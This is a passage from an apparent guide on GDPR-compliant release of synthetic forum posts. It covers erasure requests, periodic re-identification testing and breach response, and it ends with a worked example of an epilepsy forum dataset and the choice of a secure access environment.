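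An ethics committee can ask whether the study should accept such risks at all. Its approval of the original study may not cover publishing a dataset, so the team should submit the proposed form of release and some sample posts. The EDPB suggests including representatives of the people concerned in oversight bodies. A forum moderator or a patient may recognise an identifying detail that an academic would miss. The team still needs a legal basis if the committee approves, and the committee can refuse even when there is one.

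### Removal requests when the posts have no names

After someone requesting removal has helped the team find their posts, the team can ask them to confirm the request from the forum account. It should not demand a passport, which would give the team more personal data than it had before and would not prove who owns the account.

If someone asks for their writing to be removed, the prompt records show which synthetic posts to delete. Fine-tuning produces no such record, so the team can instead search for the synthetic posts closest to the person's originals in wording and meaning, and have a reviewer read the results. The team should tell the person that this search may miss traces of their writing.

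The GDPR normally gives a controller a month to respond to an erasure request. *HABIT* (2026), a set of recordings of people for training robots, promises to remove a participant's recordings from every site its makers control within fourteen business days. Its consent form warns that nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded. Forum members never signed such a form, so the team should put the same warning in its public notice before it generates the posts. The EDPB likewise wants researchers to tell people beforehand that they cannot get their data back out of a dataset once it is anonymous.

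Removing posts at someone's request can expose that person. If version 2 lacks twelve posts that were in version 1, anyone with both files can guess that the twelve were modelled on one person. *BabelFake* tells recipients which participant's data to delete. This makes sense for recordings that already show a face, but with synthetic posts the list would reveal which ones were modelled on the same user. The team can reduce this risk by handling several requests together and replacing some unrelated posts in the same update. If a post clearly identifies someone, the team should remove it immediately.

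A team that still holds the original posts can rarely be sure that the synthetic dataset counts as anonymous for that team, so it should normally agree to requests for removal. Removal makes little difference to a dataset of thousands of posts. The EDPB accepts that refusing erasure is easier to justify when a study depends on a small number of people, but a model can usually generate replacements for posts removed from a synthetic dataset. Agreements with recipients should state who answers requests, so that the people making them don't have to contact several universities.

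### Testing again after release

A dataset that was anonymous when the team published it may not stay anonymous. According to the EDPB, if the risk of identification later becomes significant, the data is personal again and the controller is accountable for what it does with that data. The EDPB recommends building a margin of safety into the original assessment and repeating the assessment periodically. A dataset that only just passes should therefore not be released openly.

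A yearly test is a sensible minimum for sensitive subjects. The team should test again sooner if someone publishes a stronger attack, a much better language model appears, or an archive of the forum leaks. It can keep a sealed sample of source posts and held-back posts, with a fixed deletion date, so that it can repeat most of the tests without keeping every original. The EDPB also expects the team to keep documentation of earlier tests.

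Discovering a problem with the data is much more useful while the team still controls it. If the data is in a secure environment, the team can close access and replace the file, but after an open release it can only stop new downloads and warn people.

### If someone is identified

If someone claims to have identified a real user from the dataset, the team should suspend access before investigating. It should save the access logs and check the claim privately against the source posts, without announcing whether the match is correct. Public confirmation would show that the attacker's guess was right. If the attacker has named the wrong person, that person may need help too.

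Next, the team should check whether the same method works on other people, because if it does, deleting one post will not solve the problem. It should ask recipients and hosting sites to delete their copies, and offer the affected person practical help, such as asking search engines to remove results.

The GDPR gives the controller 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The controller must also tell people at high risk without undue delay. The EDPB has adopted a common notification form for regulators, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts common data breach notification template for GDPR compliance*. The theft of a prompt record is plainly a breach, but it is less clear whether a successful attack on a file the team deliberately published legally counts as a breach of security. A cautious team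 would ask its data protection officer the same day.

If the team withdraws the dataset, it should leave a notice where the download used to be. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) found that there is no standard process for this and that creators often remove a dataset without explaining why or telling people to stop using it. The paper proposes posting a report on the page the dataset's permanent identifier links to, with the reasons for removal and instructions for existing users. For synthetic posts, the notice should describe the problem without repeating the post that caused it or explaining how to find the person affected.

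### A complete decision

The figures in this example are invented. A public university in the EU has made 20,000 synthetic posts from 16,000 real ones written by 400 members of a forum for people with epilepsy, an average of 40 real posts per member. The university wants to let other researchers study how patients describe their seizures.

| Matter | What the team found | What follows |
|---|---|---|
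| Terms | The forum's owner and the authors' copyright allow the release of synthetic posts that repeat no real sentence | No contractual or copyright barrier |
| Use of the source posts | National research law covers the health data, the ethics committee approved, and members had a month to opt out | Generation is lawful, and sharing needs safeguards |
| Privacy guarantee | Noisy fine-tuning with an epsilon of 2 for each post, on a model trained before the forum opened | Epsilon adds up to 80 for an average member |
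| Close matches | Readers found and removed seven retold stories among the 500 closest matches, and found none in a random 1,000 of the rest | Some may remain |
| Membership test | The attack flagged 30% of the source users and 5% of 100 members whose posts the team had held back | The dataset reveals something about who was in it |

If 0.3% of the remaining posts retold someone's story, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time. The team therefore cannot use its clean sample to confidently rule out about 60 such posts in the full dataset.

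The membership result matters because being on the forum suggests that a person has epilepsy. Suppose an employer has a text that an employee may also have posted there, and thinks the employee is as likely as not to be a member. If the attack flags the text, the probability that the employee was a source user rises from 50% to 86%, which is 30 ÷ (30 + 5). Someone could easily lose a driving job as a result. Because of this risk and the stories that may remain, the team concludes that the dataset would be personal data, and health data, if anyone could download it.

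That rules out an open download, and a research licence would not keep the file from the employer either. Requiring people to apply for access probably would, but one careless recipient could put the file online permanently. If only the code were released, other teams would have to collect the members' posts again.

The team chooses a secure environment. Approved researchers can read the posts and run their own programs, but cannot bring in outside texts or take posts away, so they cannot run the membership attack. If someone notices a retold story, the team can delete it from the only copy. The team publishes the code, invented sample prompts and test results, treats the dataset as personal data, and schedules another test in a year. Researchers must apply and wait, and cannot use commercial models, but they can still do the study the dataset was made for.

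The team could reasonably reverse this decision and offer an open download if it set epsilon to 1 for everything a member wrote, instead of 2 for each post, provided that the other findings stayed the same and the new posts contained no retold stories. Ignoring delta, an attack that wrongly flags 5% of the held-back members could then flag at most 13.6% of the source users, and an employer who started out 50% certain could never become more than 73% certain. Those limits apply to the best possible attack. If the repeated test flagged 6% of source users and 5% of held-back members, the employer's certainty would rise only from 50% to 55%. A story that only one member had told would also be at most 2.7 times as likely to appear as if that member had never posted, so a distinctive story would hardly ever appear.

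The university would have to generate the posts again to get that guarantee, probably by the voting method, because 400 people are too few for noisy fine-tuning. The new posts would contain only descriptions of seizures that the model could already write. That may be an acceptable trade-off for open access if the posts are used to train a topic classifier, but the more realistic posts in the secure environment are more useful for the university's planned study.
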